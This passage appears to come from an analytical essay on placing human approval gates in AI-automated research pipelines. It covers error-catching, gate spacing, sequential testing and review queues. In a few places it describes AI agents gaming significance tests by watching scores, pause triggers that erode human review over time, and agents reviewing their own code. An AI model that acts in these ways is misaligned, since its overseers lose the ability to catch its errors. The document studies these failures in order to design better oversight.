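Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of errors on a general test and a person catches 50%. On work produced by the same model it runs on, the AI might catch only 30%, while the person still catches 50%. The person would then be the better judge at a gate that receives such work. These figures are invented, but they show why the premise that AI judges better needs evidence from the work that reaches the gate.

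In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured how far people's errors differ from an AI's. They gave the same questions about facts, long documents and deception to people recruited online and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The model got 68.9% right. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, which is about 29% of the model's errors. Using people's answers on exactly those questions would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But choosing between the two answers by confidence raised it only to 69.3%, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

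An expert might catch more of the AI's errors than these participants did, and a stronger model would make fewer. People can also struggle with the same cases as an AI, which may explain why the tie-breakers in *Beyond AI advice* accepted more than half of the wrong AI answers.

Shared errors among AI models are a reason for an independent check, but the check doesn't always have to be a person. A proof checker or a rerun with new seeds can sometimes provide it. A second AI model from another developer is a weaker check, since models from different families can still make similar mistakes. The case for a human gate is strongest where no better independent check is available.

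### A power that people seldom use

A person who has approved a hundred projects in a row may still be worth keeping at the gate. Heidari and Mohseni point out that an AI's accuracy so far does not guarantee that it will be accurate in a new field or that it is pursuing human goals. If one project in 500 would cause a $1 million loss and the person would stop it half the time, the power to stop projects is worth an average of $1,000 per project.

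Most of that value does not require pausing the work, though. If harm builds up slowly, having someone watch the project with the power to halt it at any time may work nearly as well as a compulsory pause. A pause is worth more when the next step does immediate, permanent damage, such as using up a rare sample.

The power to decide also fades without practice. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) draws on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on the ironies of automation, which argued that automation leaves operators to deal with rare, serious failures while taking away the everyday work that kept them skilled. An organisation can insert known errors into the work to see whether its deciders catch them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including known errors in training and says that overruling the AI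 should not harm anyone's career.

### False assurance and the right of appeal

All these replies assume that the person can follow the work. If the person can't, the gate adds only a signature. *Humanwashing* (2026) criticises the common claim that a human in the loop automatically guarantees oversight and better decisions. A signature can even do harm, because others may check less carefully if they believe someone already has.

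Human approval failed in this way at A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023 its researchers reported that it had made 41 new inorganic compounds in under three weeks. Two outside chemists, Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the results and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* eventually published a correction. da Silva and colleagues rightly take this as evidence that human expertise is indispensable, but people had also written and published the original paper. Specialists with access to the data caught the errors only after publication.

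One way to test the person making a decision is to ask them to explain and defend it without the AI's help. If nobody available can do this, it is more honest to say so. Heidari and Mohseni would label such a result "verified but not yet understood" and require any later paper that relies on it to disclose that label.

The alternative is to let software decide at the gate and allow the project's owner to appeal to a person. European data protection law similarly gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions.

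In research, appeals mostly correct false stops, because a project's owner has a reason to contest a stop but little reason to contest a go. Somebody therefore also has to check a random sample of the approved projects. If the software makes 1,000 decisions, people might hear 40 appeals and examine 60 approvals, which would give them ten times as long for each case as reviewing everything. They would still miss most individual false goes, so this system suits frequent decisions that commit few resources and are easy to reverse. None of the experiments above tested such a system, so its advantage over a human gate is plausible but unproven.

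### What scientists want to keep

Scientists disagree about what to leave to AI agents. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) interviewed 17 of them and published the results in November 2026 as *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*. It groups their conditions for trust under validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. The scientists wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it had opened.

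EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) reports that a biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. Some participants worried about learning, and one early-career biologist limited their use of AI so that they could acquire skills they hoped to teach. Learning is a good reason for trainees to do some of the work themselves, but a gate would not help much, because approving an analysis does little to teach someone how to do one.

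The study is exploratory, and Ai2 builds research agents itself. Still, most of these requests are for a good record and strict access controls, which scientists could have without approving every stage.

Scientists' use of AI also differs from the biologist's rule. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed the ChatGPT messages of 1,819 academic scientists. When exploring new directions, the scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate. When developing a specific question, they usually brought their own and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests. All of them had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so sceptics are probably underrepresented.

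### Which gates the arguments support

The case for a human gate depends on what happens next if the decision is wrong.

| Gate | Arguments that support a human gate | Where a record or appeal is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Problem choice | Values, if the project is large or affects outsiders | Cheap pilots within an agreed research programme |
| Experiment launch | Acceptable risk and the power to stop, if the run is dangerous, irreversible or very expensive | Ordinary runs within fixed limits |
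| Interpretation | Accountability for published claims; shared errors, if there is no independent check | Internal results that others can easily rerun |
| Adoption | All four, if the result is hard to withdraw | Small trials that are easy to reverse |

When choosing a problem, a person may also know things that the AI does not. When Ai2 worked with researchers at Providence, a US hospital group, its AutoDiscovery system produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising but made little biological or clinical sense without expert context. This is a reason to seek expert advice, though a list of known facts and priorities might provide some of the same context. The human decision is needed to choose what to value, and a person can make that choice once for a whole programme of cheap experiments.

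At launch, it helps to require permission for only some actions. In *From Overload to Insights* (2026), scientists worked with an agent connected to a supercomputer. The agent needed human approval to edit and run code, but not to read files. For routine code with a small budget, a spending limit with a right of appeal may be enough without that approval.

Interpretation is different because a published claim has a person's name on it. Heidari and Mohseni want a named author to answer for each conclusion, but would let AI do much of the checking and replication. This is a sensible division. The person who approves a claim should be able to explain why the results support it, but doesn't need to repeat every calculation by hand.

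The case for a human gate, and for giving the person a veto, is strongest at adoption, because a false go there can cause a much larger loss than a false stop. The same reasoning does not justify letting the person approve a result that the AI would stop, because the person's judgement would have to be good enough to outweigh that larger potential loss.

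## How far apart should gates be?

Gates should be closer together when errors are frequent or serious, and further apart when reviews take a lot of time or money. If a pipeline's stages are all alike, a simple formula gives the number of hours between gates. Real stages differ a lot, so the formula is only a starting point for deciding which steps need a gate before them.

### The basic trade-off

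Suppose each gate takes *c* hours, serious errors arise at an average rate of *λ* per hour of work, and the next gate catches every error. With *T* hours of work between gates, the gates add *c*/*T* hours to each hour of work.

An error can arise at any moment between two gates, so on average the pipeline works for another *T*/2 hours before the gate reveals it. The system then has to redo that work. Errors therefore cost *λT*/2 hours for each hour of work, and the total overhead is

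*c*/*T* + *λT*/2

The first term falls as the gap grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*c*/*λ*)

If a gate takes two hours and a serious error occurs once every 100 hours, the best gap between gates is √(2 × 2 × 100), or 20 hours. The table shows the overhead per 100 hours of work at that gap and at some others.

| Hours between gates | Hours spent on gates | Hours of work lost to errors | Total |
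|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 2.5 | 42.5 |
| 10 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 80 | 2.5 | 40 | 42.5 |

A gap of 10 or 40 hours adds only five hours compared with the best gap. Because of the square root, someone would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to choose a gap that far off. A rough guess at *λ* is therefore good enough, which helps because few organisations know how often their pipelines go wrong.

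The formula comes from computing. Long-running programs save their state at regular checkpoints, so a crash destroys only the work done since the last save. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a formula for how often to save. For an IBM machine that took 15 seconds to save and failed about every 15 hours, the interval was 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and engineers have used Young's formula ever since.

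Young assumed that the operator notices a crash at once and loses the work done before it, whereas an error in a research pipeline stays hidden and spoils the work done after it. On average, either one wastes half a gap's worth of work, so the same formula applies.

That holds only if the system can tell when the error arose and keep everything before it. *Coping with Recall and Precision of Soft Error Detectors* (Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, 2016) studies hidden errors in supercomputers, where the program must go back to the last checkpoint and repeat everything since. Each error then wastes the work of the whole gap instead of half of it, and the 2 disappears from the formula. In the example, the best gap shrinks from 20 hours to about 14.

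Young also treated failures as random, although he noticed that in practice they cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. The same is likely true of AI agents that repair their own code, so after a redo it makes sense to put the next gate sooner than the formula suggests.

His other simplification, counting everything in machine time, matters more for research because an hour of a reviewer's time can be worth far more than an hour of the pipeline's. If a gate costs *g* dollars and an hour of pipeline work costs *w* dollars, the best gap is √(2*g*/(*λw*)). If a review takes two hours at $150 an hour and the error rate is the same as before, a pipeline that costs $4 an hour should stop about every 122 hours, and one that costs $400 an hour should stop about every 12. The cost of a gate also includes any time the work spends waiting for a reviewer, which can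 be much longer than the review.

Liu and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when they divided AutoResearchClaw's work into stages. An early version had 12 stages, each containing so many jobs that poor intermediate results damaged later work. Versions with more than 30 stages put too much effort into rebuilding context at each step. They settled on 23 by trial and error. These stages divide the AI's work and are not human gates, but both kinds of boundary add a fixed overhead.

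### When gates miss errors

Reviewers don't catch everything. If a gate catches an existing error with probability *q*, and each look is independent of the others, an error survives for 1/*q* gates on average. It spoils half a gap of work before the first gate and a full gap before each later one, so the average loss is (1/*q* − 1/2)*T*. The best gap becomes

*T* = √(*c* / (*λ*(1/*q* − 1/2)))

With *q* = 0.5 and the other figures unchanged, this is about 11.5 hours. It therefore seems natural to add reviews when reviewers are unreliable, since an error with a 50% chance of passing one gate has only a 12.5% chance of passing three.

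This conclusion depends heavily on each gate having an independent chance of catching an error. Suppose instead that reviewers always recognise half of the errors and never the other half, perhaps because those lie outside their field. A gate still catches 50% of new errors, but extra gates don't help catch the other half. Recognisable errors arise only once every 200 hours, so the best gap is about 28 hours, longer than it was with perfect reviewers. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, prove a related result for computers. If the delay before an error is detected doesn't depend on the spacing of checkpoints, it doesn't affect the best spacing.

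To find out which case applies, an organisation could have two people review the same work separately. If each catches half the errors and their misses are independent, about a quarter will escape both. If nearly half escape both, more gates of the same kind are a waste of time, and a reviewer with different expertise would help more.

Reviewers may also become less attentive as gates become more frequent. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer catches every error when gates are 40 hours apart, half of them at 20 hours and a quarter at 10. If each review still takes two hours, the total overhead per 100 hours of work is 25 hours with gates 40 hours apart, 40 hours with gates 20 hours apart and 55 hours with gates 10 hours apart. Adding gates in this example increases the overhead even if review time shrinks in proportion to the spacing.

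How fast reviewers' attention falls is unknown. The seven-mode AutoResearchClaw experiment could not measure it because its interventions were scripted and so unaffected by fatigue. In manufacturing, Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, warn that longer inspections strain inspectors' capacity and may lead to more mistakes. Ballou and Pazer's *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy in Serial Production* (1982) distinguishes inspectors with a known, constant error rate from erratic ones, whose error rate has to be treated as random. A tired reviewer of AI research is probably closer to the second kind.

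Missed errors are also a reason to keep old files. A gate that misses an error approves a corrupted version, and Aupy and colleagues point out that a computer may then need several saved states to get back to the last correct one. If a pipeline keeps only the versions from its last three gates, and each gate independently catches half of the errors, there is a 12.5% chance that a given error passes three gates and the last clean version is gone before anyone notices. Research files are usually small enough that a pipeline can keep every version.

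### Cheap checks between human gates

A pipeline can use more than one kind of gate. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues combine slow checks that catch every error with quick ones that catch only some. One quick detector they describe finds about half of the errors in a simulation's data with almost no false alarms. To choose between detectors, they divide *r*/(2 − *r*) by the time the check takes, where *r* is the share of errors it catches. A check that catches half of the errors scores 3.3 times as high as a perfect one if it takes a tenth of the time.

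In the running example, suppose four software checks are spaced evenly between each pair of human gates, and each check takes 12 minutes of the pipeline's time and catches half of the errors. If the human gates still catch everything, they can move from 20 hours apart to about 35, and the total overhead falls from 20 hours per 100 to about 16. Even if all the software checks miss the same half of the errors, the human gates can be about 31 hours apart, with an overhead of 18 hours per 100. Reviewers still get most of the benefit in that case, because they stop the work much less often than they would without the checks.

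False alarms are a bigger problem. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues prove that a detector prone to them is of limited use, because their program returns to its last checkpoint at every alarm. A research pipeline can ask a person to review the alarm before going back. If the person can dismiss a false alarm in five minutes, a noisy check may still be worth running, at least until the person starts dismissing alarms without reading them.

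Checks that take little time and effort can come very close together. In the tungsten oxide study, the AI agent of Ievlev and colleagues checked all 35 measurements over 8.1 hours, or about one every 14 minutes, and the whole study took less than two hours of a researcher's attention. They had the agent check every measurement because each one destroys part of the sample. They would not do this in experiments that heat a sample and measure how atoms spread through it over time, because the intervals between measurements are part of the experiment and a pause would change the result. In those experiments, the check has to wait until the series is finished.

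### Which steps need a gate

Equal spacing makes sense only if errors are equally likely, expensive and visible throughout, which they aren't in research. Repeating an hour of a large training run may cost thousands of dollars, compared with almost nothing for an hour spent choosing a question. The formula also applies only when lost work can be redone, so it doesn't cover a step that uses up a rare sample or releases a result to the public.

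Manufacturers have the same problem when they decide where to inspect a product that passes through a series of machines. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies in discrete-part manufacturing* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) describes the two extremes. Inspecting only finished products keeps inspection costs low, but by then the manufacturer has paid the full cost of making any faulty ones. Inspecting after every machine costs more, but it catches faults before more money is spent on the product and makes it easier to find the machine responsible.

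In an example calculation for the filter experiment, planning and coding each have a 10% chance of introducing a serious error, training has a 2% chance, and report writing has a 5% chance. Each gate costs $40 and catches every error made before it.

| Step just finished | Chance of an undetected error | Cost at risk in the next step | Expected loss without a gate | Is a $40 gate worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
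| Plan | 10% | $20 (coding) | $2 | No |
| Code | 19% | $1,000 (training) | $190 | Yes |
| Training | 2% | $50 (report) | $1 | No |
| Report | 6.9% | $5,000 (adoption) | $345 | Yes |

The gates go before the two expensive steps, however many hours each stage takes. The plan doesn't need its own gate, because the reviewer can catch a bad plan along with bad code just before training. It does need one if a bad plan is hard to recognise once it has become code. Without that gate, a bad plan would then reach training 10% of the time and waste about $100 on average, more than the $40 cost of checking it.

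In 1994 K. Tang and J. Tang published some practical rules for placing inspections, which *When to Inspect!* adapts to the analysis of test scores. They recommend inspecting

- after a step that is likely to produce faults;
- before an expensive step;
- before a step in which a faulty item could jam the machine;
- before a step that covers faults up.

The last rule is especially useful for research. Averaging scores from several runs can hide a failed run, and a well-written paper can hide serious problems, as it did with CodeScientist's random agents. A gate just before averaging or writing the paper makes these problems much easier for the reviewer to see.

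A related question is how much of the work to check at each point. Lindsay and Bishop (1964), in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort*, let both the location and the amount of inspection vary, and found that the cheapest plan lies at the extremes of the possible range. White's *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966) shows that, for items made in batches, the best plan under certain conditions is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. Britney's *Optimal Screening Plans for Nonserial Production Systems* (1972) extends the result to factories where production lines branch and join, given a suitable cost structure.

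Similar experiments all present the same choice, so it usually makes sense to check either all of them or none. Suppose an AI system has planned 200 similar experiments and checking each one costs $40. All 200 are worth checking if each check prevents an average loss of $190, and none are if it prevents a loss of only $10. Spot checks make sense when the value of a check changes or is unknown, for instance because the reviewer gets tired after the first 50 or because nobody yet knows how common the errors are.

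The rule is more complicated when inspectors can make mistakes. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) finds that a single cut-off still usually, but not always, separates the situations that call for inspection from those that don't. Much of the later research assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Mandroli and colleagues put 32 of 58 papers on placing inspections in that category.

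The factory models differ from research in other ways too. Most treat an item as either good or bad and assume the customer will notice a bad one, whereas a research claim can be partly right, and its users may not discover a fault for years. A factory that makes thousands of identical parts can also measure how often each machine fails, while a research team may run a project only once. The models' rules about where to inspect apply to research better than the exact optimum they calculate.

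The calculation is easy for a short pipeline. Each possible gate doubles the number of plans, so four possible gates give only 16, and a spreadsheet can compare them all under several guesses about the error rates. Shetwan and colleagues found that comparing every plan becomes impractical beyond 18 workstations.

Mandroli and colleagues also point out that removing faulty items does not improve the process that made them. If what reviewers learn at gates goes into the system's instructions and software checks, errors should become rarer and the gates can then be placed further apart, with the best gap doubling when the error rate falls to a quarter of its earlier level.

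### Repeated looks at the same results

More gates can also create errors, if the decider checks whether an experiment has succeeded while the results are still coming in.

Suppose the system plans to train 50 pairs of small models using different seeds, with one model in each pair using the old filter and the other using the new one. A decider looks at the results after every 10 pairs and declares success if they pass a 5% significance test, which a useless filter passes 5% of the time. If the filter fails, the decider waits for more data and tests again, which gives a useless filter another chance to pass by luck, just as a redo does.

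In 1969, Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how quickly the risk grows. With five evenly spaced looks, a useless filter passes at least once about 14% of the time, and with ten looks about 19%. Five independent tests would give 23%. The risk is lower here because the looks share much of their data, so a filter that has just failed is likely to fail again. With unlimited looks, though, a useless filter is certain to pass eventually.

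A sequential boundary fixes this by setting a stricter threshold at each look, which keeps the total risk of a false positive at 5%. Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold every time, about 1.6% for five looks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed one that is almost impossible to meet at first and relaxes to about 4.1% at the fifth look. Their version suits most research gates better because early results are noisy and an experiment that runs to the end faces a test nearly as lenient as the ordinary one. Pocock's is more attractive if runs are expensive and stopping early would save a lot.

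Both methods assume a fixed schedule of looks. A later method by Gordon Lan and David DeMets lets the number of looks change by setting how much of the 5% risk may be used by the time a given share of the data is in. The timing still must not depend on the results. If an agent calls the decider whenever the new filter is ahead, the correction no longer works.

These corrections are only needed for looks that can end in a claim of success. A decider who can stop a hopeless experiment early but can't declare a winner adds no false goes, although each look adds some risk of a false stop. A reviewer can also check the code and the failed runs as often as necessary without seeing which filter is ahead. An AI agent that watches the scores continuously is in effect always taking a look, so a pipeline should either hide the comparison from the agent until the planned look or prevent it from stopping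 the experiment when the results look good.

Deciding in advance what counts as a win also helps. In *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) had AI agents forecast sea temperatures under a rule that the new method must clearly beat three simple ones. Six months ahead, the new method's typical error was 0.796, compared with 0.907 for assuming that temperatures stay as they are. The other two simple methods did better than the new one, so the system recorded the hypothesis as refuted, even though the first comparison alone would have looked like progress.

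### Fixed gates and triggered pauses

A fixed gate can't prevent the damage an error does between gates. When the ion source failed during the tungsten oxide study, a human gate at the end of the day would have come after the beam had used up the remaining spots. A triggered pause can stop the work within minutes, but only if something sets it off.

In AutoResearchClaw's version, which Liu and colleagues call SmartPause, the system estimates its own uncertainty at each stage and calls in the researcher if the estimate is above a threshold. The threshold adapts to the researcher's past decisions, so the system pauses more often at stages where the researcher often overrules it and continues without pausing at stages the researcher nearly always approves.

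This is a sensible way to save attention, but it has two weaknesses. First, a system can be confidently wrong, like the small OpenAI model that Xu and colleagues tested, and pauses based on that kind of confidence would come at nearly random moments. SmartPause may measure uncertainty better. Second, SmartPause's contribution is unknown because Liu and colleagues did not test it separately from the six fixed points in CoPilot mode.

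The second weakness is in how the threshold adjusts to past approvals. Suppose a stage contains a serious error once in every 50 runs. Even if the researcher catches every error, there is a 67% chance that the first 20 runs contain none and are all approved. The system then pauses less often at that stage, which leaves fewer chances to discover that the threshold is wrong. A researcher who approves everything without reading it would cause the same effect much faster. Requiring a minimum number of randomly chosen pauses at each stage would limit both problems.

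A trigger also has to be connected to a pause. In AutoResearchClaw's fully automatic cross-validation run, the warning about identical results stopped nothing.

The sea temperature project shows how late people can step in when no human gate is scheduled. All its gates were machine gates, where AI reviewers scored the work. They were fairly strict. In the second round, the hypothesis failed twice and passed only after the system went back to the literature and added 15 references. People stepped in only four times in almost 14 hours, counting the original brief. In the most important intervention, a person told the system to start again with real observations, after it had spent nearly eight hours on a complete study of artificial data. The system had avoided real data because it would not install extra software without permission. It probably had no reason to flag that choice as uncertain,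 so a trigger might not have helped, but a person who read the first plan could have given permission in a minute.

Using fixed gates and triggers together is better than using either alone. In the running example, suppose a trigger immediately catches 60% of serious errors. The fixed gates then only have to handle the other 40%, and the best gap between them grows from 20 hours to about 32. That saves roughly seven hours of overhead per 100 hours of work. If each pause takes two hours, as a gate does, the trigger is worth having as long as it raises no more than about three false alarms per 100 hours.

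The gates before irreversible steps should stay where they are, however good the trigger is, because if the trigger misses a problem, a later gate can't undo the step.

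## How much delay do gates add, and what shortens it?

A gate can add three kinds of delay. Review time is how long the decider spends on the deliverables. Waiting time is how long finished work sits before the decider picks it up. Restart time is how long the pipeline takes to resume after a go decision, for example because another job has taken its chips. Waiting time grows fastest when AI produces more work.

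Suppose a 100-day project passes through four gates and spends a day at each, with two hours in review, 20 hours waiting and two hours restarting. The gates take up four days in all, or 4% of the project, which few people would object to.

### The limit on acceleration

The same four days matter far more once AI speeds up the other 96.

| Speed of the other work | Days of work | Days at gates | Total days | Overall speed-up |
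|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96 | 4 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 times as fast | 9.6 | 4 | 13.6 | 7.4 |
| 100 times as fast | 0.96 | 4 | 4.96 | 20 |
| Instant | 0 | 4 | 4 | 25 |

If gates take up a share *g* of the original time and everything else becomes *k* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 / (*g* + (1 − *g*)/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, the result can't exceed 1/*g*, which is 25 here. This is Amdahl's law, from computer science. Anthropic applies the same reasoning to whole organisations, and reports that human code review became a new bottleneck as its staff and AI models produced more code.

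Cutting the waiting time at gates can speed up a project more than cutting the review time. If the other work is 100 times as fast, halving the review time at each gate raises the overall speed-up only from 20 times to 21 times, while halving the waiting time raises it to 30 times. *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that finishes a task in 20 minutes and then waits three days for a review. An agent that worked instantly would shorten that process by less than half a percent.

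The limit applies to a single project. While one project waits at a gate, the pipeline can work on another, so an organisation with many unrelated projects can keep its chips busy. The reviewers' working hours then limit how many projects it can complete. At eight hours of review per project, someone who reviews for 2,000 hours a year can handle 250 projects, no matter how long the AI spends on each. Waiting is harder to avoid when each project needs the result of the one before.

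### How queues grow

A reviewer who can handle ten cases a day might seem to have room for nine and a half. On average they do, but the cases will wait a long time. In the simplest queueing model, the average time a case spends at the gate is

1 / (*μ* − *λ*)

where *μ* is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per day and *λ* is the number that arrive. For a reviewer with a capacity of ten:

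| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity used | Average days at the gate | Average number of cases there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 | 19 |

Each figure includes a tenth of a day for the review itself. Raising arrivals from 9 to 9.5 a day, an increase of less than 6%, doubles the delay. At ten a day, the queue keeps growing.

In the model, one reviewer handles every case in order of arrival. Cases arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The figures are long-run averages.

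Real gates depart from these assumptions in ways that can lengthen or shorten the delay. If AI agents all finish overnight, their cases arrive together in the morning and wait longer. More uniform reviews shorten the delay. If every review took exactly a tenth of a day, the average at 9.5 arrivals a day would fall from two days to about one, which is a good reason to require a standard set of deliverables. Sharing a queue helps about as much. Two reviewers who each get 9.5 cases a day hold each case for two days on average, but if they draw from one queue that receives 19 a day, the average falls to about one day. Both reviewers then need to understand all the work, and whoever takes a case has to sign the decision.

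Redo decisions add to the reviewer's load because the work comes back for another review. Suppose eight new cases arrive each day and the reviewer sends back 10% of all the cases they review. They then have to do about 8.9 reviews a day, and each case spends a total of one day at the gate, not counting the time for repairs. If the share sent back rises to 20%, the reviewer has to do ten reviews a day and the queue grows without limit, even though new cases still arrive at the same rate.

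Infrequent review can also cause long waits without reviewers being overloaded. A reviewer who checks submissions once a week keeps the average one waiting three and a half days, and a board that meets monthly keeps it waiting about two weeks, even if it is the only item on the agenda.

### Human review of AI-written code

The best recent evidence on these queues concerns code, which AI agents produce in large amounts and people often have to approve. Lee reports that the number of changes merged into Anthropic's code rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. These changes had already passed any review they received, so the figures don't measure how long they waited. They do show that reviewers' workload could grow twelvefold in four months if people had to approve every change.

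More code has not meant proportionally more research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output by the second quarter that AI had more than doubled what each researcher achieved. The calculation assumes that the code was as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. Coding is only part of research, so research output would have grown less than code output even if review took no time.

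Outside the AI companies, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) describes a study of 718 firms by Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton. After firms adopted coding agents, they wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not complete significantly more tasks. One junior engineer told the economists that the only senior colleague who could approve changes on a project had time to look at the engineer's work only about once a week.

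Volume may not be the main cause, though. Reviewers asked for nearly twice as many changes per submission, while submissions stayed the same size, which suggests that the drafts had got worse. If so, having the agent test and correct its work before submitting it would be better than hiring more reviewers, which wouldn't improve the drafts. Some firms may also have tightened their approval rules after outages. The data are observational, so they can't separate these explanations. Chen and Stratton's November update of the paper, which Woodruff describes in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms.

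*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the poll and could benefit from the finding about review capacity.

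AI reviewers do not seem to have solved the problem. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. The teams with the longest queues may have been the quickest to try AI review, which would hide some of its benefit. Respondents found it more useful when the company gave people time to review, when authors dealt with problems before submission, and when reviewers focused on the most important issues.

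### External approval in software

Long before coding agents, many companies required a change advisory board, a group from outside the team, to approve software changes. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by the founders of DORA, a research programme on software delivery, reported that external approval was correlated with slower delivery and slower recovery from failures, but not with the share of changes that failed.

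DORA's *Streamlining change approval* describes similar results from 2019. Formal outside review slowed delivery, and the researchers found no evidence that it reduced failures but did find support for the idea that it increases them. When approval is slow, teams release more changes at once, which makes each release riskier and its failures harder to diagnose. If each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault, a release of 50 independent changes has a 64% chance of containing at least one, and engineers then have 50 changes to check. If a company responds to failures by adding another approval, releases become even larger.

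These are correlations, and cause and effect may partly run the other way. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* mentions that companies sometimes set up boards after a series of failures. Companies with fragile software would then be more likely to have boards, and a board that prevented some failures could still look useless. The evidence that boards slow work down is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevent no failures.

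Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports separate research in which good change management correlated strongly with reliable services, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk showed no correlation. This is a reason to avoid treating all changes alike, but not a reason to abandon control.

The boards also rarely rejected changes. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of financial firms whose boards approved over 90% of major changes. If a board approves nine changes in ten and takes five days over each, the company waits a total of 50 days for every rejection. That delay may be worthwhile if the rejected change would have shut down a bank's payments, but it isn't if engineers could have reversed the change in minutes.

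DORA recommends that a colleague review each change when the author submits it, that automated tests run on it, and that only high-risk changes get further scrutiny. The board can then spend its time on coordination and on trade-offs between speed and risk. This advice transfers well to repeatable experiments that need few resources, but less well to the adoption gate, because engineers can usually undo a bad software change much faster than a company can withdraw a flawed model.

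### Ethics boards

Ethics boards are the closest thing to a compulsory human gate in ordinary science, since a study involving people often can't start without their approval. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) reports the delay for one observational study that needed approval at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Approval took a median of 286 days per site and about 4,680 hours of staff time in all, or 109 hours per site.

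Much of this came from redo decisions. About three-quarters of the sites required the researchers to resubmit at least once, but only 12% asked for a change to the substance or procedures of the study. Most requests concerned the wording of the consent form. The boards also disagreed about how much review the study needed. Thirty-one gave it a full review, ten gave it a faster one, one exempted it, and one rejected it as too risky.

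Faster reading would have helped little with delays of this kind. A standard consent form and a rule letting boards approve the study on condition that the wording changed would have helped more, and having one decision instead of 43 would have helped most. Since 2020, US rules have required a single board for most federally funded studies that involve several American institutions. The drawbacks are that a single board has less local knowledge and its mistakes affect every site.

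### Remedies and their costs

Batching means reviewing several cases together. It saves time if the reviewer has to recall the same background for each one. Suppose recalling it takes 30 minutes and each case then takes ten. In an eight-hour day, the reviewer can handle 12 cases one at a time or 32 in batches of six. But if a case arrives only every two hours, the first of the six waits ten hours for the last, and the average wait before review begins is five hours. Batching therefore helps when reviewers are overloaded and adds delay when they aren't. It suits problem choice best, because the decider has to compare ideas anyway.

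Delegation takes low-stakes cases out of the queue. If software or a junior colleague handles four of the 9.5 cases that arrive each day, the reviewer has 5.5 left. These will be the harder ones, but even if the reviewer can now manage only seven a day, the average time at the gate falls from two days to 0.67. The risk is that some high-stakes cases will be delegated by mistake. If the sorting rule misjudges 1% of the 1,000 cases delegated over 250 working days, ten high-stakes cases a year will not reach the expert. It also matters who reviews the delegated cases. In the survey that Kerner reports, 47% of respondents said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those same agents had written, which is likely to miss the errors that author and reviewer share.

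An organisation can also restrict what enters the queue. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on code review, describes how the software project Pi automatically closes proposed changes unless they come from trusted contributors. This protects the reviewers but loses good work from strangers. A research pipeline could similarly limit how many projects can await a decision at once and let the AI choose which to submit. That would give the AI more influence over problem choice, since the decider would never see the ideas it holds back.

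Another remedy is to let the work continue provisionally while the decision is pending. If the decider approves 90% of cases after 20 hours, the project saves an average of 18 hours per gate. In the other 10% of cases, the pipeline does up to 20 hours of useless work. The average loss per gate is negligible if the pipeline costs $4 an hour to run (up to $8), but rises to as much as $800 if it costs $400 an hour.

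Letting work continue provisionally means the gate no longer pauses it. A decider who knows that the next stage is nearly finished may find it harder to end the project, and some steps, such as using up a rare sample, can't be provisional. Provisional work also needs limits. For instance, the pipeline can analyse an unapproved experiment as long as nobody can publish the results or use them in other projects until the decision is made.

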